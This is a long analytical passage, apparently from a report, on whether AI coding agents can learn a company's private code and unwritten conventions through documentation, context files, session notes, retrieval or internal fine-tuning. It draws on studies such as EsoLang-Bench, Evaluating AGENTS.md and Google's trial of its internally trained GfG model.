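### Libraries and languages the models had not seen

Zhang and colleagues tested models with and without a full description of every function each task required. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they tried, solved 27% of 169 ndonnx tasks without the descriptions and 38% with them. On 187 tasks for the other library, numba-cuda, which runs Python code on Nvidia chips, its score rose from 30% to 39%. These scores slightly overstate how well the models used the libraries, since they solved some tasks by writing the function themselves instead.

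Results on the numba-cuda tasks also provide some evidence against the barrier. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model GLM-4-Plus solved 52% of the tasks without documentation, and perfect documentation added only 4 points. The tasks contained many clues that a model could interpret using general knowledge of programming Nvidia chips. Agents may therefore already be partly familiar with a private system that resembles a public one, as many private training frameworks probably do. ByteDance, for instance, built its own from Megatron-LM.

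What a model needs in order to use an unfamiliar function depends on why it is unfamiliar. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, built 1,670 tasks around 856 functions that were new or had recently changed, and kept only tasks that a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, failed three times without help. They then gave it different kinds of help:

- a plain-language explanation of how the function works: 3.2% of tasks solved
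- the function's name and parameters: 43.0%
- its source code: 50.0%
- a few examples of its use: 67.2%
- all of these together: 71.4%

Adding the parameter list to the examples raised the score from 61% to 71% for functions that had changed, but made almost no difference for new functions. The model may have learned an older version of the changed functions, so it needed to see exactly what was different. A lab that has modified public tools for its own use has many such functions.

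These three studies are weak evidence about agents because the models were small or old and, in the tests described here, answered without first running their code. Two studies on unusual programming languages show how much that matters.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising run of values in a list, in Python, JavaScript and five languages invented largely as jokes. Programs in one of these, Brainfuck, use only eight symbols to move along a strip of memory cells. GitHub has at least 340 times as many Python projects as projects in any of the five. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the other five, even with the full documentation and up to five attempts with error messages. Because the problems were the same in every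 language, their difficulty can't explain the gap, though some of it must come from the languages being deliberately awkward.

Three months later, the two researchers and a colleague repeated the test on four of the languages with agents that could keep files from one problem to the next and run their code any number of times. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems. In Befunge-98, where a program is a two-dimensional grid, the same model solved all 80 problems, up from 11.2% in the earlier study.

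The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. They tested the output and reused the working parts on later problems. When the researchers banned this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Describing the method in words didn't help the weaker agents, but giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small library of working helper code raised its total from 12 problems to 64.

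Not every agent adapted. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25% across the four languages, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11%. All six agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from bug reports in public Python projects, so those scores were a poor guide to which agents could adapt to something new.

Unfamiliar code and conventions have not been much of an obstacle for the best agents when they could try things out and immediately see what went wrong. A lab's configuration language probably allows this, but a job on 16,384 chips doesn't, because each trial is expensive and the result may take hours to interpret.

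### Constraints that nobody states

Running the code also helps only if the result reveals the mistake. Many of a project's rules produce no error message when someone breaks them. These include using the existing helper function instead of writing a second one, following the project's conventions, and fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the report mentions only one place.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark published on 27 October 2026, tests for this kind of rule. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has a commercial interest in how people see the limits of other companies' models, but its method is more careful than most. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Every task has weighted grading criteria, some of which are "blocking". A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero,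 and any other solution earns the weight of the criteria it meets. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 45% of the tasks.

On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, Grok 4.7 at 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon at 26.3%. The same four models scored between 47% and 55% on version 1.1. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that the older version already graded adherence to project conventions. Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers conditions an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. It also has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, so unstated constraints are only one possible reason for the lower scores.

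The models had probably read many of these open-source projects in training, so missing data is not a good explanation for the low scores. They also could not rely on recalling a project's own fix to score well, because in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted.

Those who see undocumented expertise as a barrier to automation can argue that if agents miss unwritten rules in projects whose whole history is public, they will miss more in a lab where some of that history was only spoken. Others can reply that these misses come from a general weakness in inferring what people want, which developers have strong reasons to fix for all their customers, so labs may have no problem specific to private code to solve.

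## Can an agent learn a lab's systems by reading and using them?

One reply to premise 3 of the barrier argument is that an agent can learn a lab's systems in much the same way new engineers do, so the lab never has to retrain the model. New engineers don't know the lab's private code or unwritten rules either. They search the code, copy a configuration that worked for somebody else, make mistakes and ask colleagues.

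### A first job on an unfamiliar scheduler

A lab might ask an agent to launch a training job on 2,048 chips, using a scheduler that exists only inside the company. Coding agents already take similar steps in ordinary software work.

1. The agent searches the scheduler's source code and finds the part that reads job files. It now knows every setting that a job file can contain. This step reaches expertise in private files.
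2. It reads the configurations of past jobs. Every job with more than 1,000 chips has a setting that keeps it inside one pod, and smaller jobs leave the setting out. Nobody wrote this rule down, so the agent has to infer it from the evidence in old records.
3. It opens the incident notes and finds an engineer's report on a large job that ran slowly because the scheduler had spread it across pods. The agent now has the reason for the rule. The same search can reach evidence in chat messages if the lab lets the agent read them.
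4. It runs a small trial on two servers, and the scheduler rejects the job within seconds.
5. It reads the error message, which shows that the job file lacks a budget code. The source code lists a dozen valid codes, but the team decided in a meeting which one this project should use. That decision is unwritten but explainable, so the agent has to ask someone.
6. It records the budget code, the pod rule and where it learned each of them in a file that the next session will read. Expertise that only the team had is now in a private file.

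None of these steps gives the agent tacit knowledge. It can launch the job, but its notes will be of little help two weeks later, when it has to judge whether a dip in training speed justifies stopping the run.

The agent is most likely to go wrong at the fifth step, because it can guess a code instead of asking. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested a similar case, using a project with two login modules that offered the same function. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a record of the decision, agents called the choice "a genuine tie", guessed, and got it wrong every time. When an earlier session had recorded the decision, a new session always got it right. The test was small, and the record stated the answer outright. But a frontier model and a much smaller one had identical scores, so a stronger model did not help when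 the information was missing.

### Instructions written for agents

A lab can also write down its rules before an agent needs them. Many software projects now include a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of a session. It typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions.

Controlled tests of these context files have found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and model-generated files lowered it by 2%, but either difference could be chance. Model-generated files also raised costs by more than 20%, because the agents ran more tests and read more code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*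 (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks and also found no measurable effect on correctness. The agents mostly failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which a context file could not have fixed.

However, Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents follow the instructions. Agents used a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when its instruction file mentioned them, and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. This matters more in a lab than in a public Python project, because a lab's agent has to use internal tools that it wouldn't think of by itself.

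Meta's data engineers reported better results on private code. *How Meta Used AI to Map Tribal Knowledge in Large Scale Data Pipelines* (Meta, 2026) describes a data pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three languages. Agents working on it often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names produced wrong output without any error.

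The engineers set up more than 50 specialised agent tasks in a single session. Two agents mapped the code. Eleven others read every file and answered five questions about each module, such as how people usually modify it, which hidden patterns break the build, and what "tribal knowledge" its code comments contain. Other agents wrote up the answers, reviewed them in three rounds and corrected them. The resulting 59 context files, each 25 to 35 lines long, covered more than 50 previously undocumented patterns. In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with these files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens.

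(Meta puts the size of all 59 files together at under 0.1% of a model's input. At about 1,000 tokens each, that is roughly right for one file and a million-token input. All 59 would take up about 6%.)

The agents found this knowledge by reading files, although Meta describes it as having lived only in engineers' heads. The files already contained the evidence, but nobody had put it together, so the exercise provides little evidence about expertise that exists only in people's heads. The post also gives no count of correct edits before and after, although subtly wrong edits were the original problem.

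Meta's engineers argue that tests on public projects understate the value of context files, since models already know projects like Django from their training. That familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear gain on little-known projects. The quality of the files may matter too. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) found that, on public code, guidance the researchers had repeatedly probed and revised worked better than guidance written in one go or no guidance.

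*Knowledge Activation* extends the idea to a whole company. The March 2026 version proposed packaging each procedure as a "skill", a short document with the steps, tools, rules and checks for one task, which an agent loads only when it needs it. A June revision added a report on 87 such skills at Yahoo and a survey of 67 engineers. The 40 active users estimated that the skills saved them 2.6 hours a week on average.

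The survey measured whether engineers found the skills useful, not whether agents completed more tasks correctly. It had no control group, and half of the active users had also received a more capable model around the same time. According to the report, some users had out-of-date copies of the skills, and agents sometimes picked another team's skill and gave wrong guidance. The skills did not cover machine-learning work, so Yahoo's experience is only indirect evidence about training infrastructure.

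### Notes from one session to the next

Somebody has to write instructions in advance, but an agent can write notes while it works. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents that kept nothing between sessions, including the widely used OpenHands. Others have the model write notes that later sessions load automatically.

Li and colleagues show how much notes can help when every attempt gets a clear result. Their system, MemCoder, runs each program that a model writes. If the program passes its tests, the system keeps the code as an example. If it fails, a model works out which function the program misused and writes a guideline for next time. One guideline was to convert raw inputs into the library's own array type before comparing them, the kind of step models had skipped when given only the documentation. GLM-4-Plus solved 33% of the ndonnx tasks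 with retrieved documentation alone and 69% with these notes added. The average gain across all models and settings was 18 points, without further training.

Larger projects are harder. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used 111 tasks from 90 real projects, and records of an agent's work on 3,634 earlier tasks in those projects. The researchers kept only tasks where a note had helped a reference model, then gave the same notes to five other models. Four of the five solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more tasks with the notes than without them, but these differences were too small to rule out chance. All five needed fewer steps.

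The researchers also tested four existing memory systems, which had to write notes from the same records and pick one for each task. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, the model did no better than it did without memory. The records contained useful experience, but the systems mostly failed to deliver it in a usable form.

Other work suggests what better notes would look like. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a lesson from one type of task can make an agent worse at another. An agent that used all its notes for every task did slightly worse than one that never updated its notes, while an agent that used only notes from the same type of task did better than both. *CoReMem* (2026) studied tasks that follow one another in a changing project, as they do at work. Its notes raised the number of tasks solved per token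 by 41% on average, and were most valuable when they pointed to a specific place in the code or a check the agent could run.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A lab could instead fine-tune the model on its private code. This is a form of internal training, which means further training on an organisation's own code, documents, logs and work records. Three studies compared such fine-tuning with retrieval.

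*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) compares retrieval with fine-tuning on private C++ code from the Tencent department that runs WeChat. The researchers split 120,000 files into about 915,000 pieces, mostly single functions. In each test, a model saw 20 lines of code and had to write the next one. For retrieval, a search program found the five pieces most similar to those 20 lines and placed them before the lines. For fine-tuning, the model trained on the 120,000 files and saw only the 20 lines during the test.

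*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) uses two private IBM projects and counts the edits a model's suggestion would need to match the right answer. Zhang and colleagues had models write and filter their own practice problems from a library's documentation, then trained the models on those problems. The table gives the average of six models for Wang and colleagues, and the result of one model for each of the other two studies.

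| Test | No help | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: next line exactly right | 24.8% | 53.8% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues: numba-cuda tasks solved | 16.0% | 25.0% (given all the right documentation) | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Finkler and colleagues: edits needed to fix a function call (fewer is better) | 84 | 82 | 42 | not reported |

Retrieval did better than training at Tencent and worse in the other two rows. One likely reason is the quality of the search. At Tencent, a simple keyword search worked best, while one of the more elaborate methods did no better than picking code at random. Finkler and colleagues used a general text-matching model and no keyword search. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval methods located fewer than a quarter of the functions that a task needed, so the table shows their results with all the right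 documentation supplied. Even then, training did better in five of six comparisons. Another difference is that the Tencent models saw similar code, while those of Zhang and colleagues saw descriptions of functions.

Fine-tuning and retrieval also have different drawbacks. At Tencent, fine-tuning took between 3.5 and 41 hours on eight chips and lowered the models' average score on HumanEval, a standard test of general programming, from 45% to 34%. The keyword index for retrieval took two minutes to build, but the longer inputs cut the speed at which the models processed text by 78%. Retrieval kept improving as the searchable code grew from 90,000 to 120,000 files, while fine-tuning had almost stopped improving.

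The fine-tuned models had at most 8 billion parameters, and no model in these studies explored the code before answering. An agent that gets useless search results can try different words, open the file that defines a function, or run the code. The results therefore probably understate what a current agent can learn by searching, and they don't settle whether fine-tuning would still help such an agent.

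### Can a model with fixed parameters build up skill?

Lee thinks all these methods lack something. He compares using an agent to staffing an office with a different temporary worker every week, each of whom has good general training and leaves careful notes for the next. This works well for a receptionist or a pharmacist, but badly in jobs where people improve over years by noticing patterns that never make it into the notes. A training engineer who has watched 20 large runs probably has such a job.

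Lee partly accepts the argument that an agent can learn a lab's systems because it reads far faster than a new employee. But an agent can't hold a whole company's code in its input. The 120,000 Tencent files contain 401 million tokens, about 400 times what fits in a million-token input, so the agent still has to find the right part.

A second answer is that an agent can record what it learns in scripts as well as sentences. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent whose model never changes and which keeps all its knowledge in a folder of scripts and notes. It worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive tasks, and had to write a script to establish any fact from the log of its past actions. In a training cluster, a similar agent might not be able to describe what a healthy run looks like, but it could write a script that compares today's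 step times with those of every earlier run. Such scripts might capture some of what an engineer knows by feel. The agent would still have to think of the comparison, and Lee argues that many insights start as hunches that a person can't yet express as a sentence or a program.

The third answer is to release new models often. A lab can train the model it releases in the autumn on what its agents learned in the spring, much as Google has trained a model on its private code. This is a good reply to Lee, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that retraining is unnecessary.

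Agents also have an advantage over employees in how easily knowledge can be shared among them. An experienced engineer can be in only one meeting at a time and may resign, but a written note can guide a thousand agents on the same day. If the note is wrong, it can mislead all of them.

### What a trial costs

Learning by trial depends on trials that use little compute. In the scheduler example, the rejected job used no chips. Once the agent has fixed the job file, a five-minute trial on two servers with eight chips each takes 1.3 chip-hours, and the agent can tell immediately whether the setting worked. It could try every reasonable value of that setting within a few hours.

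An hour on 16,384 chips takes 16,384 chip-hours, more than 12,000 times as much, and the lab has to interrupt a production run to free the chips. The result may also be hard to interpret. Marin's engineers tried several remedies for their loss spikes, and one seemed to work for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned.

Some faults that usually appear at large scale can be reproduced with little compute, such as the bug that crashes one process in a thousand at startup. With one process per chip, an agent could launch an 8-chip job repeatedly and have an even chance of seeing the crash within about 87 launches. At five minutes each, those launches would take about seven hours and use 58 chip-hours. An agent could easily do this work, which a person would find tedious, but it would first need a reason to suspect the bug.

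Repeating small, short runs doesn't help when a fault comes from many chips acting at once or depends on the length of the run. ByteDance's slow startup on 2,048 chips came from processes queuing for one small database, and eight processes would be too few to form much of a queue. The fault in the SmolLM3 data loader depended on run length because the loader's index grew with the planned number of training steps. Simulators that replay a recorded cluster reduce the compute needed for practice, but they probably won't reveal faults missing from the recording.

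Small trials can also miss mistakes unrelated to scale. Swapping the two field names in Meta's pipeline raised no error, so an agent that only checked whether the job ran would have wrongly recorded that the swapped names were correct. To catch the mistake, it would have to compare the output with a known correct result, which somebody would first have to supply.

Full-scale trials are just as expensive for people, so engineers rarely get to experiment on 16,384 chips. They learn most of what they know about that scale from production runs they were watching anyway. An agent with access to the logs of those runs could study all of them, including those from before the current engineers arrived. But it would miss anything the engineers noticed and did not record.

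## What has training on a company's own code and logs achieved?

A lab can also train a model on its private code and records, so that it starts each task already familiar with the lab's systems. Several technology companies have done this for ordinary software work. Google, which has published the fullest account, trained a version of Gemini on about a trillion tokens of internal records and compared it with ordinary Gemini in a trial with 29,000 developers.

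### Early versions at Meta and Google

Meta's CodeCompose, which suggests the next line as an engineer types, is an early, simple example of a tool trained on a company's own code. In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) write that Meta built it partly because much of the knowledge about its internal tools was hard to find in the source code or known to only a few developers. A typical question was how to upload a table to Hive, a data-storage system, from Hack, Meta's own programming language.

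The engineers started from InCoder, a public model with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on a few billion lines of Meta's code. They used only the latest versions of files changed in the previous two years and left out code no longer in production, which kept the model from learning outdated habits and bugs that had since been fixed. The training took four days on 128 chips, or about 12,300 chip-hours. At full scale, Meta's Llama 3 405B training run used more chip-hours than that every hour.

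To test the model, the engineers hid a line in each of 20,000 files it had not seen. It reproduced the hidden line exactly 40–58% of the time, depending on the programming language. This was 1.4 to 4.1 times as often as the public model did. About 16,000 engineers later used CodeCompose. They accepted 22% of its suggestions, and it wrote 8% of the code they changed.

CodeCompose showed that a few days of further training can teach a small model a company's names and habits. But completing a line of code is much easier than running a training job, and the surrounding code often contains strong clues to what is missing.

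Google was doing similar work and also trained models on records of how its developers worked. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) describes logs that linked small edits to build results, reviewers' comments and the changes that followed. Google also tuned its completion models on records of which suggestions developers accepted, rejected or corrected. By 2024, AI was completing half of the characters in its developers' code.

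### A trillion tokens of Google's work

Most of Google's code is in a single repository with billions of lines, and its engineers depend on internal tools for editing, review, storage and scheduling jobs. Public code contains little of this. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google turned records of its engineers' work into training data for a model called Gemini for Google (GfG).

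The data fall into six categories. The percentages come from a sample mixture the researchers give as an illustration, so Google's actual proportions may differ.

- Code generation (25%): code that Google's developers wrote, arranged so that the model learns to fill a gap in a file as well as to continue from the end.
- Activity timelines (23%): the sequence of searches, documents and tools that engineers used during a task.
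- Issues and fixes (22%): bugs, failed builds and failed tests, along with the changes that fixed them.
- Change generation (20%): proposed code changes, reviewers' comments on them, and the edits that resolved the comments.
- Knowledge (5%): technical documentation, design documents and an internal question-and-answer site.
- Logs and performance (5%): records from running services, including traces that follow a request from one server to the next, and past changes that made code faster or reduced its memory use.

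About two thirds of this mixture shows engineers at work, searching, breaking things, fixing them and responding to criticism. Training on it can therefore teach a model some of the expertise that is evident only in logs.

### How a failed build becomes a training example

Engineers rarely write down how they fixed an error, but Google's code editor logs every edit, so software can recover many of the fixes from the logs. Kini and colleagues illustrate this with an editing session of five snapshots.

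1. The engineer changes a file and runs a build. At snapshot 2, the build fails with an error message.
2. The engineer makes more edits. At snapshot 5, the build succeeds.
3. Software compares the files at the two snapshots. The difference is the edit that fixed the build.
4. The software saves a training example. The input is the broken code and the error message, and the target is the edit.

Training then adjusts the model to raise P(Δ | C, E), the probability it assigns to the edit Δ given the broken code C and the error E. Training measures the model's error only on the changed tokens, so the model gets no credit for copying unchanged lines.

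Google extracted millions of examples this way without anyone labelling them. Some probably include unrelated changes, since an engineer may also rename a variable or start another task between the two snapshots. The researchers describe a compiler error as an automated review comment, so they could train on human reviewers' comments in the same format, with the comment in place of the error message.

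A lab could do something similar with its training cluster. When a job crashes at launch and an engineer relaunches it successfully with a changed configuration, the change is probably the fix. The method would suit common failures that end in a clear success. It would be much less useful for a run that is slowly getting worse, because the logs may never show a moment when somebody solved the problem.

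### Why the first attempt damaged the model

Google built its first version of GfG with continued pre-training, which means training a model on new text after its general pre-training is complete. The resulting model was good at maintaining Google's code but had lost much of its general ability, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training changes the parameters that hold the model's older skills, and when all the new text is alike, nothing in the training pushes the model to keep skills that the text doesn't use.

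Google then mixed some of Gemini's original pre-training data back in with the internal data, which is called data replay. It also began training on the internal data from an earlier checkpoint, before the final phase of Gemini's general pre-training, which is called mid-training. Kini and colleagues measured the percentage of general programming problems that each of the three models solved at the first attempt.

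| Model | Data-science problems | Writing code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| GfG with continued pre-training | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| GfG with mid-training and data replay | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

Continued pre-training halved the model's score for writing code from a description and nearly eliminated its ability to solve competitive programming problems. Mid-training with replay recovered between 70% and 89% of the losses, but the model still solved 28% fewer competitive programming problems than ordinary Gemini. Google introduced both changes together in this test, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

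After the training on the trillion tokens, Google added internal examples to Gemini's usual post-training data, the examples or feedback that shape how a model carries out tasks. Some were editing requests that developers had typed, with a record of whether the developer accepted, rejected or rewrote the result. Others came from code migrations, database queries and questions to internal chatbots. People reviewed the examples for quality, which would have been impossible for all trillion tokens.

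### Problems with the training itself

Besides forgetting, training on Google's internal data caused a routing problem. Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A balancing mechanism normally spreads the tokens fairly evenly, but the internal data were so uniform that the router kept sending tokens to the same experts. These experts received more tokens than they could handle, and the model dropped the excess.

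When the model's test scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run, the engineers investigated, found the dropped tokens and customised the routing to spread the load again. Kini and colleagues don't explain what they changed.

That omission is a small example of the undocumented expertise in dispute. A reader learns that the failure exists and how to recognise it, but would have to work out the fix again. Training on internal data is meant to pass engineers' knowledge on to agents, yet Google needed skilled training engineers to make it work. Frontier labs already employ such engineers, so the method would take some of their time, but needing them is not a reason it would fail there.

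Some training data also made the model worse. To teach the model how developers work through a task, Google took past code changes and generated a plausible series of steps leading to each one, such as searches, opened files and reasoning. This data interfered with post-training and made the model worse at function calling, the exact format an agent relies on to use its tools, although the researchers had expected it to improve the model's reasoning.

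Google also found that it had to match its internal data to the format of Gemini's original pre-training data, because custom formats had caused problems in post-training. The engineers learned this by trial and error, but another lab that reads the paper can avoid at least this mistake.

### The trial with 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to use either GfG or ordinary Gemini, without telling them which. Most of them used the model through a coding agent in their editor, which could plan a task, edit several files and use test results to correct its work. The analysis covered seven full working days. Versions based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger of the trial's two models, accounted for 97% of the use.

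Kini and colleagues also compared the finished models on benchmarks. All the results are relative to ordinary Gemini.

| Measure | Where | Change with GfG |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | Trial | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | Trial | −8.9% |
| Share of suggested code blocks that developers accepted | Trial | +4.5% |
| Submitted code changes that used the agent | Trial | +11% to +14% |
| Survival of accepted code | Trial | +16.8% |
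| Google's internal software engineering tasks | Benchmark | +5% |
| Google's internal code transformations | Benchmark | +4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports in public projects) | Benchmark | +5% |
| Aider, with edits written as search-and-replace blocks | Benchmark | +13% |
| Aider, with edits written as a standard list of changed lines | Benchmark | −6% |
| IMO AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | Benchmark | −6% |
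| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist academic questions) | Benchmark | −16% |

The researchers interpret the fall in iterations per turn as developers needing fewer rounds of conversation to get what they wanted. Code survival measures how much of the accepted AI-written code lasts. *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容* (Yamashita [山下], 2026) describes it as the share of AI-written lines that nobody had changed 14 days later.

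GfG's 5% improvement on benchmarks and its 23% reduction in iterations can differ this much because they measure different things. Suppose a task needs a build rule that refers to one of Google's internal libraries. Ordinary Gemini writes the rule in the form common in public projects, the build fails, and it gets the rule right after two more attempts. GfG gets it right the first time. A benchmark that checks only the final code gives both models the same score, although the developer waits through three attempts with Gemini and one with GfG.

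This explanation fits developers' experience in the trial, where ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. The same difference could also explain the improvement in code survival, since code that follows local conventions needs less rewriting later. The share of suggested blocks that developers accepted, the trial measure closest to a benchmark score, rose by only 4.5%, which also fits the explanation. Chandra and Tabachnyk had warned two years earlier that benchmark-style measures "are often only rough proxies of user value".

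The drop on Humanity's Last Exam is compatible with the trial's results because developers editing Google's code seldom need the specialist academic knowledge that the exam tests. A model can lose some of that knowledge without anybody in the trial noticing. Kini and colleagues conclude that the training preserved the model's fundamental intelligence. This is fair for some abilities, since GfG scored slightly higher than ordinary Gemini on abstract puzzles and graduate-level reasoning, but the 16% fall on the exam is a real loss. It might matter more to a lab than to a typical Google team, because tracing a numerical fault in a training run can require mathematics as well as knowledge of the code. A lab could keep the ordinary model for such problems.

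### How far to trust the result

A blind, randomised trial of this size is much stronger evidence than the small tests of context files and notes, but there are reasons to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere. Some developers given ordinary Gemini complained that the quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get GfG back. This suggests that they had used GfG before the trial. If so, part of the difference may come from losing a tool they were used to. The blinding was also imperfect, since these developers noticed the change.

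The paper also gives only relative changes. A 16.8% increase in code survival could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 10% to 12%, and a company deciding whether to train its own model would weigh these very differently.

Google has also used GfG on several large maintenance projects. In its advertising business, engineers needed to replace 32-bit ID numbers with 64-bit ones before the numbers ran out. The model wrote 80% of the code changes, and Google estimates that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. Another project updated 5,359 old test files in three months, and developers submitted about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. The main bottleneck was human review. These comparisons with manual work show that the model was useful, but not how much its internal training contributed.

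The project closest to work on training infrastructure is ECO, a system that finds wasteful code in Google's data centres. Its model receives source code and measurements of where a program spends its time, then proposes a faster version for people to review. ECO has made more than 6,400 changes with a success rate above 99.5% in production, and Google estimates that it saves the equivalent of 500,000 processor cores per quarter. A tool that can connect code to measurements of running programs could plausibly help with slow training jobs too. But ECO improves the ordinary programs that run Google's services, where a person can measure each change separately. In a training job, thousands of chips wait for one another, so it's harder to separate the causes of a slowdown.

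Three limits matter most for the dispute about automation. Kini and colleagues did not compare GfG with retrieval, the obvious cheaper alternative. At IBM, Finkler and colleagues found that training did better than retrieval even when both methods had the same information, but their model was small. In the Google trial, internal training helped even though both groups had an agent that could try things and learn from test results. However, the researchers don't report how much of Google's documentation the agent could search, so better retrieval might have closed some of the gap.

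The researchers also used an older base model, choosing Gemini 2.5 Pro over newer versions such as Gemini 3 because their internal test data were most complete for it. A stronger model may benefit less from internal training if it is better at working out unfamiliar code for itself, or more if it can learn more from the same records. The trial can't show which is the case.

All the reported tests concern general software work. None requires the model to choose a parallelism scheme, diagnose a stalled training run or decide whether to restart one. Even a successful internal model could learn from the company's data only what had been recorded by the time of its training. GfG is good evidence that a company can teach a model its private libraries, tools and conventions, which are part of training engineers' expertise, but the evidence about the rest is indirect.

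### A small set of checked examples

Teaching a model a particular skill may not require a trillion tokens. In *Software Engineering LLMs*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a 92-billion-parameter coding model used by more than 100,000 developers inside a large technology company. They don't name the company, though one of them works at Huawei. The company pre-trained the model itself and has put it through several rounds of post-training. Full rounds use so much computing power that they follow a schedule. Between rounds, teams test new data by training an existing checkpoint on it and seeing what improves.

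To improve refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, the researchers built RefactorForge, a system that produces practice tasks with answers that software can check. For a typical task, the system finds a function it can safely rename. Standard programming tools make the change throughout the project, which provides a known correct answer. The system then creates tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and reruns the project's existing tests to check that nothing else broke.

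Another coding agent, the teacher, attempts the task without seeing the answer or the hidden tests. If its solution passes, the system saves the whole attempt, including the searches, tool calls and edits. The researchers collected 4,572 successful attempts, about 72.5 million tokens, and trained the 92-billion-parameter model on them. These attempts contained less than half a percent as many tokens as the coding data from the model's previous round of training.

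The model's score on RefactorBench, a test of refactoring, rose by 18 percentage points. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5 points, even though none of the new examples involved fixing bug reports. Results for building new projects from scratch improved with two of the agent programs that the researchers tried and got worse with two others, so what a model learns with one set of tools may not carry over fully to another.

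These examples came from 306 Python repositories, and the researchers don't say that any were internal. The study is therefore evidence about a method, and about a company that maintains its own model, but it isn't a test of private data. The tasks were also narrow, since 96% involved renaming something.

A lab could still use the same method on its private training code. Software could make thousands of small, correct changes to job files or data loaders, run a short test of each, and save an agent's successful attempts. This would be far harder for run management. Nobody can write a quick test that fails if an engineer was wrong to leave a fluctuating run alone, because the answer may depend on what the run would have done over the next two weeks.

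### Learning from corrections

People's corrections may be the best available signal for work like this, and Meta has begun to collect them on a large scale. According to an internal memo that The Information reviewed, the company asked engineers to use its coding agent, MetaCode, and submit at least one code change a week. Meta encourages them to fix the model's mistakes and send in the corrections.

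In the memo, Meta vice president Maher Saba wrote that engineers' use of the agent and their feedback had already improved the coding ability of Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta announced in July 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta planned to use the corrections in post-training for a later model known internally as Watermelon. The report gives no measurement of the improvement, so Saba's statement shows that Meta thinks the method works, but not how well it works.

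Corrections take more effort to collect than build logs, but each one probably carries more information because it marks a place where the model was wrong and an expert knew better. If 5,000 engineers (an assumed figure) each submitted one change a week, Meta would have 260,000 examples after a year, far fewer than the millions of build fixes that Google extracted automatically. In training infrastructure, though, corrections could capture some expertise that engineers would never think to document. An engineer asked to list everything an agent should know about launching a job will forget most of it, but will notice when the agent chooses the wrong setting.

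Google also appears to be relying more on its internally trained models, according to sources familiar with the company cited in The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which summarises another report by The Information. Google can't release these models publicly, but they could help it build better models for its customers. Its co-founder Sergey Brin required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks. These engineers probably include some of the people who run Google's training jobs, and their work with agents would be more relevant to automating infrastructure than most of the data behind GfG. The Decoder reports no results from training on that work.

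In April 2026, Meta also announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would record what employees typed and clicked and turn it into training data. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. By June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It later suspended the programme after further protests and an internal leak of the collected data (Business Standard, September 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data*).

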